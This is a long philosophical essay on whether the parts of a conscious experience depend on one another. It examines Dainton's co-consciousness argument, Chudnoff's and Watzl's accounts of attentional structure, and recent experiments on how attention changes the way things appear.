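The philosopher Casey O'Callaghan argues that some experience is irreducibly multisensory, meaning that some of its character belongs to no single sense. *Multisensory Processing and Perceptual Consciousness* (2016) illustrates this with a person who sees and hears a kettle boil. The person may experience the kettle as the common object of sight and hearing, and this aspect would be neither visual nor auditory.

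Two people in identical kitchens might both see steam coming from a kettle and hear a hiss. One hears the hiss as coming from the kettle, while the other hears it as coming from a radio just behind the kettle. If the kettle looks exactly the same to both and the hiss sounds exactly the same, but their total experiences still differ in character, then those experiences are more than a visual part and an auditory part that happen to occur together.

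An atomist about character can accept this, just as they can accept Ehrenfels's claim that a melody is more than its notes. The example assumes that the hiss sounds the same in both kitchens. O'Callaghan's view would support holism about the hiss only if hearing it as the kettle's changed how the hiss itself sounded, in a way that only a seen kettle could.

The extra element, the experience of the kettle as both seen and heard, seems impossible without seeing and hearing something. An atomist will say that this element is a way the larger audiovisual part is organised, not a separate part, and that the larger part could occur without anything else. If the element does count as a part, it depends deeply on other parts, and partial holism is true. But the dependence would run in only one direction, as with the thought "That hurts!" and the pain, and the seeing and the hearing would be as independent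 as before.

O'Callaghan's account may also not cover every case. Brogaard and Chudnoff contrast seeing someone speak with holding a tomato that one also sees. If the character of the speech experience derives entirely from the individual senses and that of the tomato experience does not, then experiencing a common object doesn't always involve something beyond the individual senses. The McGurk film would then be a poor example of irreducibly multisensory experience, even though it shows that the senses interact.

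### Seeing and hearing by turns

All of this assumes that people see and hear at the same moment. In *Is consciousness multisensory?*, Spence and Bayne (2014) question that assumption. They tentatively accept the *unisensory view*, on which a person never has experiences from different senses at once, at least for sight, hearing and touch. Someone who seems to see a tree while hearing a bell may be rapidly alternating between the two experiences as attention switches from one sense to the other.

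Their main reason is that if people had experiences from several senses at once, researchers should by now have published clear evidence of it, and such evidence is largely missing. Most people will feel sure that they see and hear at the same time, but they might feel just as sure if experiences of sight and hearing alternated fast enough. The illusions don't settle the matter either, because the brain can combine a beep with a flash that occurs a few hundredths of a second earlier or later without producing an experience of both at the same instant.

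This is a cautious argument from an absence of evidence, and a well-designed experiment could overturn it. If Spence and Bayne are right, though, the grey of the wall and the buzz would never be parts of the same momentary experience, so neither could depend on the other as a part of the same whole. People who hear "da" while watching the film would be hearing it at moments when they were not seeing the lips. They would then all the time be doing what atomists say is possible, which is hearing a sound with exactly this character without any sight to go with it.

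## Does being experienced together change each part?

Someone looking at a wall sees its left and right halves together, even if people never see and hear at the same instant. So at least some experiences are co-conscious, and Dainton thinks this fact alone can support a holism about every part of every total experience. His argument doesn't require that a sight ever change a sound. He set it out in *Stream of Consciousness*, just after arguing that the parts of an experience mostly don't change one another's ordinary features. Ten years later, he still thought dependence arising only from unity was a more promising basis for a strong holism about everything than Gestalt effects were.

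### From togetherness to holism

Dainton begins by granting the atomist that co-consciousness makes no difference to the ordinary features of an experience, such as colour, shape, pitch and loudness. He calls this assumption the *Indifference Principle*. On this principle, muting a television doesn't change how the picture looks. He doesn't think the principle is strictly true, but it lets him isolate the effect of co-consciousness. He calls the ordinary features the *local* character of an experience.

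Suppose that a person's total experience consists only of hearing a bell and seeing a tree. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The hearing and the seeing are co-conscious, and there is something it is like for them to occur together.
2. Their togetherness is not a third experience. Nothing else is going on in the person's consciousness, not even the thought that the two are occurring together.
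3. So the togetherness must be a feature of the hearing and the seeing themselves. Co-consciousness is symmetrical, so both of them have it.
4. Besides its local character, the hearing therefore has a *global* property, which is being co-conscious with a seeing of this kind. The seeing has a matching property.
5. A full account of what it is like to have the hearing must include its global property as well as its local character.
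6. An experience could not have existed with a different character (essentialism about character), so this hearing could not have existed without a seeing of this kind.

The same steps apply to every other part of every total experience, because the parts of a total experience are co-conscious by definition. The pressure you feel on the sole of your right foot is co-conscious with everything you see and think at that moment. According to Dainton, each of these experiences contributes to the global character of the pressure, and the pressure contributes to theirs. The resulting holism is complete, and it is necessary because it would hold for any possible creature with more than one experience at a time.

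Step 2 is hard to deny. If the togetherness were a third experience, the person would need to have it together with the hearing and the seeing, which would seem to require a fourth experience, and so on. In *How to solve the problem of phenomenal unity*, Wiese compares a regress facing accounts of unity with one that Bradley raised about relations. Bradley argued that if a relation is an extra item that joins two things, something else must join it to each of them.

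Step 4 could be weakened to say only that the hearing has the global property of being co-conscious with some other experience, which could be a toothache as easily as the sight of a tree. Dainton replies that this leaves out the fact he set out to describe, that the person experiences the bell together with *this* sight. He adds that every part of the hearing is co-conscious with every part of the seeing.

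### Replacing the tree with a wall

Suppose the person had been facing a grey wall when the bell rang. According to the Indifference Principle, the bell would have sounded the same. The table lists the properties of each part.

| | Facing the tree | Facing the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Local character of the hearing | A high, clear ring from the left | A high, clear ring from the left |
| Global property of the hearing | Being co-conscious with a sight of green leaves | Being co-conscious with a sight of flat grey |
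| Local character of the seeing | Green leaves on branches | Flat grey |
| Global property of the seeing | Being co-conscious with a high, clear ring | Being co-conscious with a high, clear ring |

If only local character counts, exactly the same auditory experience could have occurred with the wall. If global properties count too, the person facing the wall has a different auditory experience, even though it sounds the same.

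Dainton also suggests a second way to describe global properties, which treats an experience as co-conscious with itself. The hearing and the seeing then share one global property, that of belonging to an experience made up of a ring of one kind and a sight of another. When the wall replaces the tree, this property changes for both parts. Every part of a larger total experience would also share one global property, so a change in any part would change that property for all of them.

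Dainton counts two wholes as the same type only if they are indistinguishable overall and each part of one has an exactly similar part in the other. Even a leaf turning over on the tree therefore changes the type of the whole. The hearing of the bell is then replaced by a new one, but only in the sense that the same ring is heard alongside a slightly different view of the tree.

The *whole* experience couldn't have been the same with a wall in place of the tree. Dainton holds that a total experience depends on having exactly the parts it has, and compares it to a quantity of water. If one puddle in Britain had been missing, the total would have been a different quantity of water, but the puddle on his porch could have been just the same. So the whole's dependence on its parts doesn't show that they depend on it.

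### Types and tokens

Suppose instead that the tree had looked exactly the same to the person, but a different group of brain cells had produced the experience. Dainton counts this as a different particular experience, or *token*, of the same *type*. Could the hearing of the bell have occurred with this duplicate?

According to *type holism*, a part's dependence is generic, meaning that it can occur only alongside experiences of a certain type. A duplicate could therefore replace an experience that actually accompanies it. On *token holism*, the dependence is rigid, so the part can occur only alongside the particular experiences that actually accompany it, not duplicates of them.

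| What makes this hearing the one it is | Could it occur with a duplicate of the tree experience? | Could it occur with the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| Its local character | Yes | Yes |
| Its local character and the types of experience that accompany it | Yes | No |
| Its local character and the particular experiences that accompany it | No | No |

Dainton argues that only the types can affect what an experience is like. By definition, the duplicate has the same phenomenal features as the original, so replacing one with the other could not change what it is like to hear the bell. But he also thinks an experience can have phenomenal *properties* that go beyond its phenomenal *character*. If someone had a replica whose experiences were exactly like theirs, the person's hearing of the bell would be co-conscious with their own seeing of the tree and not with the replica's, although the two seeings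 would have exactly the same character. If being co-conscious with that particular seeing is essential to the hearing, token holism follows. A total experience would then have no separable parts, however complicated.

The replica case shows that co-consciousness connects particular experiences, but not that those experiences couldn't have been co-conscious with others. Marriage also connects particular people, most of whom could have married someone else. Dainton offers token holism only as an option for those willing to adopt a very strict standard of identity.

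Type holism can also lead to token holism, depending on how we count experiences. In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne tells experiences apart by subject, time and phenomenal property. Suppose that Anna hears the bell at noon, and that this hearing could only have been hers and only at noon. If type holism is true, the hearing must occur with a tree experience of a certain type, which must also be Anna's and at noon. On Bayne's way of counting, there can be only one such experience, so the hearing needs that very one. Dainton avoids this result by individuating experiences by their physical basis instead of their subject. We can't settle which way of counting is right from how the bell sounds.

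### Where does the togetherness belong?

The move from step 2 to step 3 is the weakest point in the argument. When two pencils lie parallel on a desk, their being parallel is a feature of the pair, not a third pencil or a feature of either pencil by itself. In the same way, the togetherness of the hearing and the seeing could belong to the pair without changing what either is like.

Dainton says there is no other option once we reject a separate awareness that joins the two experiences. But he also counts any combination of experiences as an experience, so the togetherness could belong to the combined experience of hearing and seeing. He describes a total experience as including both its parts and the relations between them, such as co-consciousness. We can therefore mention the togetherness when we describe the whole, without adding anything to the character of hearing the bell.

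Bayne uses this option in *Phenomenal Unity*, where he says that a headache and the sound of a trumpet are unified because a single experience contains both as parts. So what it is like to have them together is what it is like to have the containing experience. This experience isn't a further item alongside the headache and the sound, so Bayne doesn't need a third part to join them.

Fazekas (2024), in *The Phenomenal Quality of Complex Experiences*, defends a more general view that also suits the atomist. He argues that most experiences have discernible parts, which can recur in other experiences and might occur alone. In his view, the character of a complex experience depends on the character of its simplest parts and the structure they form. If he is right, someone who knows what the simple parts are like can work out what an unfamiliar combination is like from information about its structure.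 For example, a person who had heard this bell and seen this tree, but never both at once, could work out in this way what it would be like to experience them together.

That seems plausible for the bell and the tree, though it would be a bolder claim about the Kanizsa triangle. It shows how an atomist can explain the character of the combination without adding anything to the bell's ring. It doesn't refute Dainton, who can say that the person already knows what togetherness is like from other pairs of experiences.

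The field holism that Lee describes treats the whole as more basic than its parts, but Dainton's argument gives no reason to regard either as more basic. In his argument, the hearing gets its global property from its relation to the seeing, which is another part, and he also thinks that the whole couldn't exist without its parts. Lee allows for a view on which neither the whole nor the parts determine the other. Chuard finds this view odd, because it would make it hard to explain why wholes and their parts always share so many properties at the same place and time.

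Lee also draws a comparison with music, which Chuard quotes in his article on experiential parts. A section of a performance might be beautiful in its own right or only because it belongs to a beautiful whole. Lee was discussing experiences that last for some time, but the hearing of the bell could likewise have its togetherness only because it belongs to a larger experience. An atomist can accept that, just as someone can accept that a dull bar belongs to a beautiful sonata and still find the bar dull.

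### Could the bell contain a hint of the tree?

Dainton says little about what a global property feels like, except that it is unlike any sensory quality and as familiar as anything could be. Luke Roelofs's 2015 thesis *Combining Minds* is more definite, comparing the way each experience in a unified field indicates the others to *amodal perception*, in which we perceive something as continuing where we can't see it. The front of a house, for instance, looks like the front of something with a back. On this view, when we hear the bell while seeing the tree, the experience of hearing would include some sense of the sight that accompanies it.

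If hearing the bell includes such a sense, the objection about the pencils fails, because the togetherness would affect the hearing itself. But it is hard to tell whether the hearing does include it. People may notice that the bell isn't the only thing they are experiencing, but their awareness of the tree could explain this. A general sense of "something more" wouldn't be enough for Dainton either, since he needs the hearing's global property to differ depending on whether the person also sees a tree or a wall.

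Simple experiences also raise a problem. Dainton rejects what he calls the *holographic* conception, on which each part of an experience encodes the character of the whole, because an itch is too simple to encode a whole visual scene. Yet he also concludes that the global property of each part reflects the character of the whole, and it is unclear how an itch could do that.

The obvious answer is that the itch is only related to the visual scene and doesn't contain a copy of it, just as a bookmark can be inside a long novel without having a plot. This removes the problem, but it also supports the atomist, because all the detail about the tree then belongs to the visual experience, and the global property looks like an ordinary relation. Dainton would resist this conclusion because he thinks co-consciousness is neither fully intrinsic nor fully extrinsic to the experiences it joins. He needs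 something between a copy of the scene and a mere relation to it, but he doesn't independently describe what that would be.

### Is the result trivial?

When a bakery opens next to a house, the house gains the property of being next to a bakery. If all such properties were essential, no house could have stood on a different street. This kind of holism would be true of everything, so we would learn nothing specific about experience from it.

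Dainton can say that co-consciousness is different because it is an experienced relation. The person experiences the ring and the leaves together, whereas nobody needs to experience the position of the house. Co-consciousness also reaches every part of the ring, while the bakery touches only one side of the house. Dainton considers the objection that when someone looks at a yellow circle on a white wall, the intrinsic features of the experience all lie within the circle's edge. He replies that if the person also hears a buzz, the buzz is outside the edge but not wholly external to the experience of the circle, because nothing separate from the two experiences joins them. He concludes only that we have the option of treating global properties as relevant to an experience's identity.

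This reply keeps the holism from applying to pebbles, but it doesn't establish step 5. Someone who hears a bell and a quieter whistle may experience the bell *as louder than* the whistle. That relation is experienced too, yet the bell could sound just as loud without the whistle. So an experienced relation between two things needn't be part of what each is like, and Dainton needs a further reason to think that co-consciousness is an exception.

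Sprigge would deny that we can separate what a part is like from how it relates to the rest. In a passage Dainton quotes, he says that a shape moving to the right across the visual field changes in a way that is inherent to it. Being on the right is a relation, but it seems to be part of how the shape looks. If so, being beside one thing rather than another might also be part of how it looks, and so might being accompanied by a bell.

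The first step is reasonable, but the others don't follow from it. A shape could look to be on the right whether a tree, a wall or only darkness was to its left. It needs a visual field with a right-hand side, which is a much weaker requirement than Sprigge's. A sound doesn't gain a comparable position in the visual field merely by accompanying what we see.

*Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* (2024) argues more broadly that the qualities of experience are relational. We never perceive green alone, only something green, and we feel pain in some part of the body. The article concludes that only the whole field of experience, with its internal relations, can be the object of analysis. But even if green must always belong to something, it doesn't follow that we must experience that thing together with a bell. The relation between the green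 and the leaf holds inside the part of the experience that presents the tree, and an atomist can leave that part intact.

### What Dainton and the atomist agree on

Dainton accepts that a yellow circle with the same local character could appear alone, beside another colour, or with different sounds and thoughts. This is most of what atomists meant to claim. Hume thought that perceptions are separable, and he could still think so while accepting that a perception which occurs alone doesn't occur with others. Dainton doesn't claim to have vindicated Sprigge, since he says that co-consciousness doesn't produce the dependence between ordinary features that Sprigge believed in.

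The cello engineer's task shows that this holism has little to do with the ordinary features of experience. If global properties count, the engineer can never reproduce in the dark what the note was like in green light, even with a perfect copy of the sound, because removing the light changes the global property. We can know this without an experiment. Introspection could not easily settle whether the togetherness belongs to each part or only to the whole, because both sides can describe the total experience in the same way.

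Dainton admits that his case depends on an unusually strict standard for what counts as the same experience, and that this standard has no practical use. Complete holism is true by that standard, but by a more ordinary one, the person could have had the same experience of hearing the bell while seeing the wall instead of the tree. He defends the strict standard by arguing that anyone who ignores global properties will have at best a superficial understanding of the unity of consciousness. An atomist can avoid that charge by describing the ring, the tree and the fact that the person experiences them together.

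## Does attention make every part depend on every other?

Dainton's case for complete holism relies on togetherness, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether togetherness adds anything to the parts. Shifts of attention are much easier to notice. A woman sitting in a jazz club with an itch can concentrate on the itch and then on the saxophone. Her experience clearly changes, even if the itch gets no weaker and the band no louder. Chudnoff thinks attention puts everything a person experiences into an order, and that each experience gets some of its character from its place in that order. The order would include both the itch and the music, unlike a Gestalt.

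### Theme, thematic field and margin

Chudnoff takes this idea from Gurwitsch, who divided a total experience into three parts. The *theme* is what the person is attending to, the *thematic field* is whatever else they experience as relevant to the theme, and the *margin* is the rest. James had distinguished only a focus and a margin. According to *The Field of Consciousness*, an article comparing the two philosophers, Gurwitsch saw that James's margin contains both relevant and irrelevant material.

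In one of Gurwitsch's examples, a person thinks that Columbus discovered America in 1492, either while considering the great voyages of discovery or while considering the growth of Spanish power in the sixteenth century. The theme is the same in both cases, but the thematic field is different. Gurwitsch held that the thought itself appears in a different light in each context, so the two experiences differ in more than their surrounding thoughts. A stray thought about lunch would be marginal in either context.

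Some things in the thematic field are closer to the theme than others. In Chudnoff's example of looking at a house, the closest may be the things physically nearest to it. For someone thinking about the moment in *Hamlet* when Claudius walks out of the play, closeness could depend on relevance to the story, and for someone working through a proof, on how directly each step bears on the current one.

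### What an experience presents, and how

Chudnoff's argument relies on the distinction he drew for Rubin's vase between *content*, which is what an experience presents, and *manner*, which is how the experience presents it. Seeing that a coin is round and feeling that it is round have this content in common but differ in manner, and that difference is enough to give the two experiences different characters.

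The Columbus thought has the same content in both contexts, so Chudnoff locates the difference in the manner in which a person experiences it. He thinks theme and thematic field are related much as figure and ground are in Rubin's vase. What a person attends to tends to appear as one definite thing, such as a news report, while the hum of the air conditioner and the barking of a neighbour's dog merge into a vague background. The theme and its background also affect the manner in which the person experiences each.

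### The argument from centrality

Chudnoff starts with one relation, *more central than*, which he leaves undefined. He assumes that no experience is more central than itself, and that if A is more central than B, and B than C, then A is more central than C. Two experiences may also have no order between them. He then uses this relation to define the other terms:

- An experience is in the theme if nothing is more central than it.
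- It is in the margin if it is not more central than anything.
- It is in the thematic field if something is more central than it and it is more central than something else.
- Two experiences are *centrality-related* if one is more central than the other.
- Two experiences are *centrality-connected* if a chain leads from one to the other, and each neighbouring pair in the chain is centrality-related.

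The woman in the jazz club hears a saxophone, hears a piano and feels an itch, experiences like those Watzl (2014) uses as examples in *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*. When she attends to the saxophone, it is more central than the piano, and the piano is more central than the itch. When she attends to the itch, it is more central than both instruments, but perhaps neither instrument is more central than the other. In that case, the instruments are not centrality-related to each other, but they are still connected through the itch.

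| | She attends to the saxophone | The pianist stops | She attends to the itch while both play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxophone | Theme | Theme | Margin |
| Piano | Thematic field | (silent) | Margin |
| Itch | Margin | Margin | Theme |

Chudnoff's argument then has nine steps:

1. An experience has its place in the order because of its centrality connections to other experiences.
2. Any two experiences in a total experience are centrality-connected.
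3. So an experience has its place because of its connections to every other experience.
4. An experience has its character partly because of its place, for example because it is in the theme, the thematic field or the margin.
5. So an experience has its character partly because of its connections to every other experience.
6. An experience could not have had a different character (essentialism about character).
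7. So an experience depends for its existence on its connections to every other experience in the total experience.
8. Anything that depends on all those connections depends on the total experience.
9. So every experience depends for its existence on the total experience it belongs to.

If the argument works, even the experience of the itch depends on the experience of the piano. Chudnoff assumes steps 6 and 8 and supports step 1 by saying that nothing else could explain an experience's place in the order.

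### Ranks or scores?

Each experience might instead have its own degree of attentiveness, which could explain the order among them. Suppose the saxophone experience scores 8, the piano 5 and the itch 2. Their order would follow from these scores, just as the order of three people by height follows from each person's height. An atomist could then say that the saxophone experience would still score 8 if it occurred alone.

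Watzl rejects this proposal. He works with the reverse of Chudnoff's relation, which he calls *peripherality*: the piano is peripheral to the saxophone when the saxophone is more central. He compares attention to stacking books in the order one wants to read them. The purpose of attention is to prioritize some things over others, and a reader can order the books without first scoring each one. Watzl concludes that an account of attention doesn't need separate degrees of attentiveness.

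This is not obviously right, because scoring can be an efficient way to rank things. Someone ranking a hundred job applications might well score each one instead of comparing them in pairs.

Watzl also appeals to the *biased competition* theory of attention. On this theory, groups of neurons that represent different things inhibit each other, and signals from brain areas involved in motivation and decision-making favor some groups over others. Attention then depends on how active each group is compared with the others. A critic could reply that this comparison follows from how active each group is, much as a difference in height follows from two heights. But the groups also have to compete. If one person's neurons respond strongly to a saxophone while another person's respond weakly to an itch, the itch isn't in the background of the saxophone. So centrality seems to require a real connection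 between experiences, which supports step 1.

### Is there always a path?

Chudnoff defends step 2 by pointing out that every experience has a place in the order, and that the order contains most central and least central experiences. He concludes that a path must lead from any experience to any other, but this doesn't follow.

Suppose a driver talking on a hands-free phone has just four experiences. Seeing the road is more central than seeing the grass verge, and hearing the caller's voice is more central than hearing the hiss on the line. No other pair is ordered. By Chudnoff's definitions, the road and the voice are in the theme, and the verge and the hiss are in the margin. Every experience has a place, but no path leads from the road to the voice or the hiss. If the driver also saw the dashboard, and this experience was less central than seeing the road but more central than seeing the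 verge, the driver would have a thematic field, but there would still be no such path.

The definitions leave this gap because an experience is in the theme as long as nothing is more central than it, even if it isn't more central than everything else. We could fill the gap by adding the premise that the theme contains exactly one experience. If the total experience has finitely many parts, we can then start from any part and keep moving to something more central until we reach the theme, so every part is connected to every other through it. Chudnoff mentions a unique centre in a footnote, but he doesn't make it a premise of his argument.

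It would also be enough to assume, more weakly, that everything in the theme is more central than everything in the margin. The hiss would then be less central than both the voice and the road. This is plausible for most drivers, but it is a further claim about how attention works. Someone who divides their attention between two unrelated tasks might be an exception.

A defender of step 2 could instead say that the driver has two separate experiences, each with two parts. Watzl argues that attentional structure is part of what makes something a conscious experience, much as chemical bonding is part of what makes something a molecule. If he is right, experiences with no attentional path between them don't form a single total experience. But this defense works only for those who already accept a strong theory of consciousness.

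The philosopher Farid Masrour also explains unity in terms of paths, though of a different kind. His *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity* offers an alternative to Bayne's view. On Masrour's account, two experiences are bound together if the person also experiences a specific relation between what they present. For example, someone might hear a rumba as coming from behind the bartender they see. Chains of such bonds then unify everything the person experiences. This account builds the unity of the whole out of local relations, so connections between all the parts don't by themselves show that the whole comes first.

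Another possible exception to step 2 is a state in which attention is spread perfectly evenly. In a comment under his blog post *How attention shapes consciousness*, Watzl accepts that such a "flat" experience is possible, and says he has heard people suggest that it may happen in some kinds of meditation. Nothing in it would be more central than anything else, so it would contain no paths of Chudnoff's kind. Watzl suggests starting from the relation *at least as central as*. Everything in a flat experience is at least as central as everything else, so Chudnoff could use this relation to restore the paths. This wouldn't help with the driver unless the road and the voice could be compared in centrality.

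### Does every other experience affect a part's place?

Even if there is always a path, step 3 requires each experience to owe its place to *every* other. In the table, the saxophone stays in the theme and the itch stays in the margin when the pianist stops. Chudnoff's examples of places in step 4 are the theme, the thematic field and the margin. If an experience's place is just which of these it is in, neither the saxophone nor the itch owes its place to the piano.

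He could answer that an experience's exact place matters, including how many others are less central than it. Removing the piano would then change the saxophone's place, but step 4 would become much harder to believe, because the saxophone would change slightly in character whenever one more faint sound joined the background. Watzl points out that, on this view, none of a person's current experiences could have existed if their attention had been even slightly different.

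Watzl also considers a weaker version, on which each experience is essentially central, essentially in the field or essentially at the fringe, but its exact place could vary. This still rules out some combinations. If this itch is essentially central and this saxophone experience is essentially in the field, they could not both have been central. Jonathan Schaffer, who defends holism about the physical universe, argues that constraints of this sort support holism. Watzl notes that Schaffer's argument needs further, more controversial assumptions, including some about what explains such constraints.

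Even an experience's exact place in attention may not depend on what the other experiences are like. If a trumpet replaced the piano and was just as central, the experience of the saxophone would still have as many experiences below it, in the same arrangement. It would then depend deeply only on a very broad kind of whole, one with something in the piano's place but not necessarily a piano, much as brown depends on something brighter. Similarly, if a wall replaced the tree while a bell rang, and was exactly as central, the experience of hearing the bell would not change.

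### Does the Columbus thought change?

According to step 4, an experience gets some of its character from its place in the order. The Columbus example doesn't quite support this, because the thought is the theme in both contexts and could have the same place in the order in each. If the thought's character differs between the contexts, the difference seems to come from what the surrounding thoughts are about. That would be evidence that a thought's character depends on its relevant context, but not that it depends on an itch in the margin.

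An atomist can also explain the difference as one of emphasis. In Watzl's example, two people think "I will walk to the café". *Walk* is central for the person who had planned to cycle there, and *café* is central for the person who had planned to walk to the bank. Similarly, *America* might be central to the Columbus thought when someone has been thinking about voyages, while Columbus's Spanish backers come to mind when they have been thinking about politics. A thought with either emphasis could presumably occur without those earlier thoughts. A historian of Spain, for example, might think of the discovery in political terms as soon as someone mentioned the date.

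People who examine their own thinking disagree about whether attention affects what thinking is like. Fortney (2018) finds remarks by the philosophers M. G. F. Martin and Ian Phillips that suggest it doesn't, and remarks by Chudnoff and an earlier author, Maher, that suggest it does. Fortney thinks behavioural evidence favours the view that attention gives conscious thought a centre and a periphery. Even if he is right, conscious thought could have this structure without each thought being different in itself.

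### Do attended things look different?

Perception offers better evidence. In experiments by Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues, people kept their eyes on a central point while a striped patch appeared on each side of it. An attended patch with 22 per cent contrast looked much the same as an unattended patch with 28 per cent. As Jung (2026) explains in *Beyond Veridicality*, the philosopher Ned Block concludes from this that attention can change the character of an experience without changing its content. Jung replies that content includes the role an experience has in guiding action, so the contents of the two experiences can differ without either being an illusion.

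Some psychologists have suspected that attention affects people's answers in such experiments, not how the patches look. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience with decision biases*. Their analysis covers 505 people in three experiments, in which a dim striped patch appeared very briefly on only some trials. In the first two experiments, participants sometimes said whether a patch had appeared and sometimes adjusted the contrast of a new patch to match what they had seen. For some participants, a small circle flashed just before the patch was due, drawing attention to that side of the screen.

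After seeing the circle, participants reproduced the patch with higher contrast in all three experiments. Showing the patch more often, or penalising participants more heavily for missing it, mostly affected how often they reproduced any patch. In the third experiment, where participants only had to reproduce what they saw, showing the patch more often no longer had an effect, but the circle still did. This is strong evidence that the circle changed appearances and not just decisions. The circle also raised the reproduced contrast when there was no patch, perhaps because attention strengthened visual noise or because the circle itself left a trace. The researchers warn that other kinds of attention may work differently.

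In these experiments, attention goes to a particular location. Ishaq and Goddard (2026), in *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli*, report a similar effect when the attended and unattended things are in the same place. They alternated two frames of different colours at a speed where people tend to see two translucent surfaces at once. One frame contained the silhouette of an object, which drew attention to it. Each frame was on half the time, but to the 28 participants the display looked, on average, like one in which the silhouette's colour was on about 56 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, people deliberately attended to one of two equally noticeable frames. The shift was smaller, and at that speed it was not statistically significant.

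This measure compares the two frames with each other, so it doesn't show whether the attended colour looked stronger, the other colour looked weaker, or both.

These studies all suggest that attention makes a shallow difference to how things look. An unattended patch can match the apparent contrast of an attended one if its real contrast is higher. Watzl thinks changes in the stimulus can match attention's effects on appearance in general. If attending to the saxophone makes it sound louder, a technician can produce the same loudness by turning up its microphone while the listener attends to something else.

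Watzl adds that the two experiences would still feel different, because hearing a loud saxophone in the background is not like concentrating on a quieter one. The technician can't reproduce the saxophone's central place. Chudnoff needs this difference to belong to the hearing of the saxophone itself, but Watzl attributes it to how the parts of the experience fit together. In another post, *Structures of the Mind*, he says that someone who shifts attention from reading a text to the colour of a window can keep the same parts and change only the relation between them.

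### A stack of books

If Watzl is right about this, a total experience is more than a collection of parts. Someone who knows everything about each book in a stack still doesn't know which is on top. Similarly, the saxophone, the piano and the itch don't by themselves determine which of them is central. Watzl concludes that the existence of the parts can't fully explain the existence of the whole.

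An atomist might count the peripherality relations as further parts, so that the parts still explain everything. Watzl replies that a chemical bond isn't another ingredient of a molecule, and that treating it as one threatens a regress like Bradley's. Peripherality relations also can't occur without the experiences they relate, whereas atomists hold that the parts of an experience can occur separately.

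This argument refutes only the claim that a whole is nothing more than its parts. It doesn't affect Chuard's view that the parts *and their arrangement* determine the whole, because a difference in attention is a difference in arrangement. It doesn't establish holism either. Each book in a stack could have been on a different shelf, and moving one to the top doesn't change its text. An atomist about character can accept the corresponding view of experience, which Watzl calls *attentional construction*. On this view, facts about the whole hold partly because of facts about its parts and partly because of how attention connects them.

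Watzl still thinks attention probably provides the best case for holism. He finds it more plausible that being peripheral is essential to an experience of a saxophone than that the saxophone's exact sound depends on everything else in the experience, as Sprigge believed. He also prefers this argument to Dainton's, because centrality makes a noticeable difference to experience, while co-consciousness adds nothing distinctive that could show whether it is essential to the experiences it joins.

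But he finds the argument inconclusive, because it depends on what we count as the same experience. Suppose Q is exactly how the saxophone sounds to a listener, including its pitch, timbre, loudness and apparent distance. On the conception of experiences that Bayne uses, this listener's having Q at this time is an experience. Q doesn't determine whether the saxophone is central, so this experience could have occurred with a different distribution of attention, or with no other experiences at all.

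Chudnoff could object that Q is not specific enough. He defines experiences in terms of fully specific phenomenal properties, and Q leaves open whether the saxophone is in the theme or the margin. Watzl would answer that Q is as specific as a property of the saxophone experience can be, because centrality is a relation between that experience and others. Similarly, a shade of red can be fully specific without determining whether a patch of that shade is to the left or right of a blue one.

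The transfer test can't settle this disagreement, just as it couldn't settle the one about Dainton's global properties. A saxophone heard with no other experience present can't be in the background of anything, however perfectly an engineer copies the sound. Chudnoff would say that the match has failed, while an atomist would say that the saxophone sounds exactly the same and only its relation to other experiences is missing.

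## Does a moment of experience depend on what comes before and after?

When a pianist plays a B on its own, it sounds like a plain note. If the pianist first plays a slow scale of C major and stops on that B, the note seems to strain towards the C that should follow. This is Wertheimer's leading note, and he thought its strain came from the whole melody. But when the listener hears the B, the earlier notes are over and the later ones haven't sounded yet, so the whole melody is not a total experience at one time.

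Earlier notes may simply cause a later note to sound the way it does. Orange juice tastes sour after a spoonful of honey because the honey has changed the drinker's tongue and brain, and a sourer juice could presumably taste the same without the honey. The scale may similarly prepare the listener's brain to hear the B as straining. Someone who knows a song that opens on its leading note might hear the strain in the first note. If so, a listener needs an expectation to hear the strain, and hearing the scale is just one way to acquire it.

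Dependence on later notes would be much stranger. If the pianist stops right after the B, the listener still seems to have heard the strain, which is partly why the missing C is annoying. A later chord might show that the piece had changed key and that the B was not a leading note. The listener would then think of the B differently, but this seems to be a new experience of a remembered note, not a change in how the note sounded at the time.

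### The thought before the blackout

Chudnoff raises the same problem about his dot proof, which begins with the thought that a triangle of dots can represent the first *n* positive whole numbers. He compares three cases:

- Someone has this thought and goes on to complete the proof.
- Someone has it as the first step of the proof, but blacks out before finishing.
- The thought just pops into someone's mind.

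The thought in the completed proof should feel the same as the thought before the blackout, because the two people can be in the same brain states until the blackout. The thought before the blackout should also feel the same as the stray thought, because it is the first step and the rest of the proof never happens. But according to Chudnoff's holism, the thought in the completed proof feels different from the stray thought. These three judgements can't all be true, because the first two imply that the thought in the completed proof feels exactly like the stray one.

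An atomist would deny that the completed proof makes any difference to the thought. Chudnoff insists that it does, although he calls this a conjecture because the thought has never popped into his own mind. He could say that the experiences in the completed proof and the blackout differ from the start, but then two people with the same brain states, surroundings and history could have different experiences now just because one of them was about to black out. He considers this too radical. Instead, he denies that the thought before the blackout is like the stray one, because the person who is about to black out has set out to prove something and so already has intentions and anticipations about the steps to come.

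This solves the puzzle, but it gives up any dependence on later experience. In Chudnoff's account, the larger experience affects the thought only through mental states that exist at the same time. The person who blacks out never grasps the proof, yet their thought has the same character it would have if they did. Someone who confidently began a "proof" of a false theorem could presumably have a first thought with the same feeling of leading somewhere. So the thought needs at most an expectation of the rest of the proof. Whether it depends deeply on that expectation is a question about the parts of a single moment.

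Chudnoff recommends Edmund Husserl for further work on the problem. Husserl held that each moment of consciousness includes a retention of what has just passed and a protention, or anticipation, of what is about to happen. Such views are close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* calls the retentional model, on which we experience change within episodes that have no significant duration themselves. If this model is right, the strain in the B may depend on how the listener retains the scale and anticipates the C while hearing it.

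### Experiences as successions

Chuard defends a bottom-up account of experiences that last for some time, such as hearing a line of a song. He thinks a longer experience is just a succession of very short ones, whose features and relations completely determine what the longer experience is like. Unlike atomism about character, this view allows the short experiences to depend on one another.

On the simplest notion of a part that holists and atomists could share, a long experience has a part in every shorter interval it fills. In *Experiential parts*, Chuard argues that this isn't enough. If you see a professor slip on the ice and hear them scream, the hearing occurs during the seeing but isn't part of it. He therefore requires a temporal part to match the whole, for as long as the part lasts, in both what it is like and what it presents.

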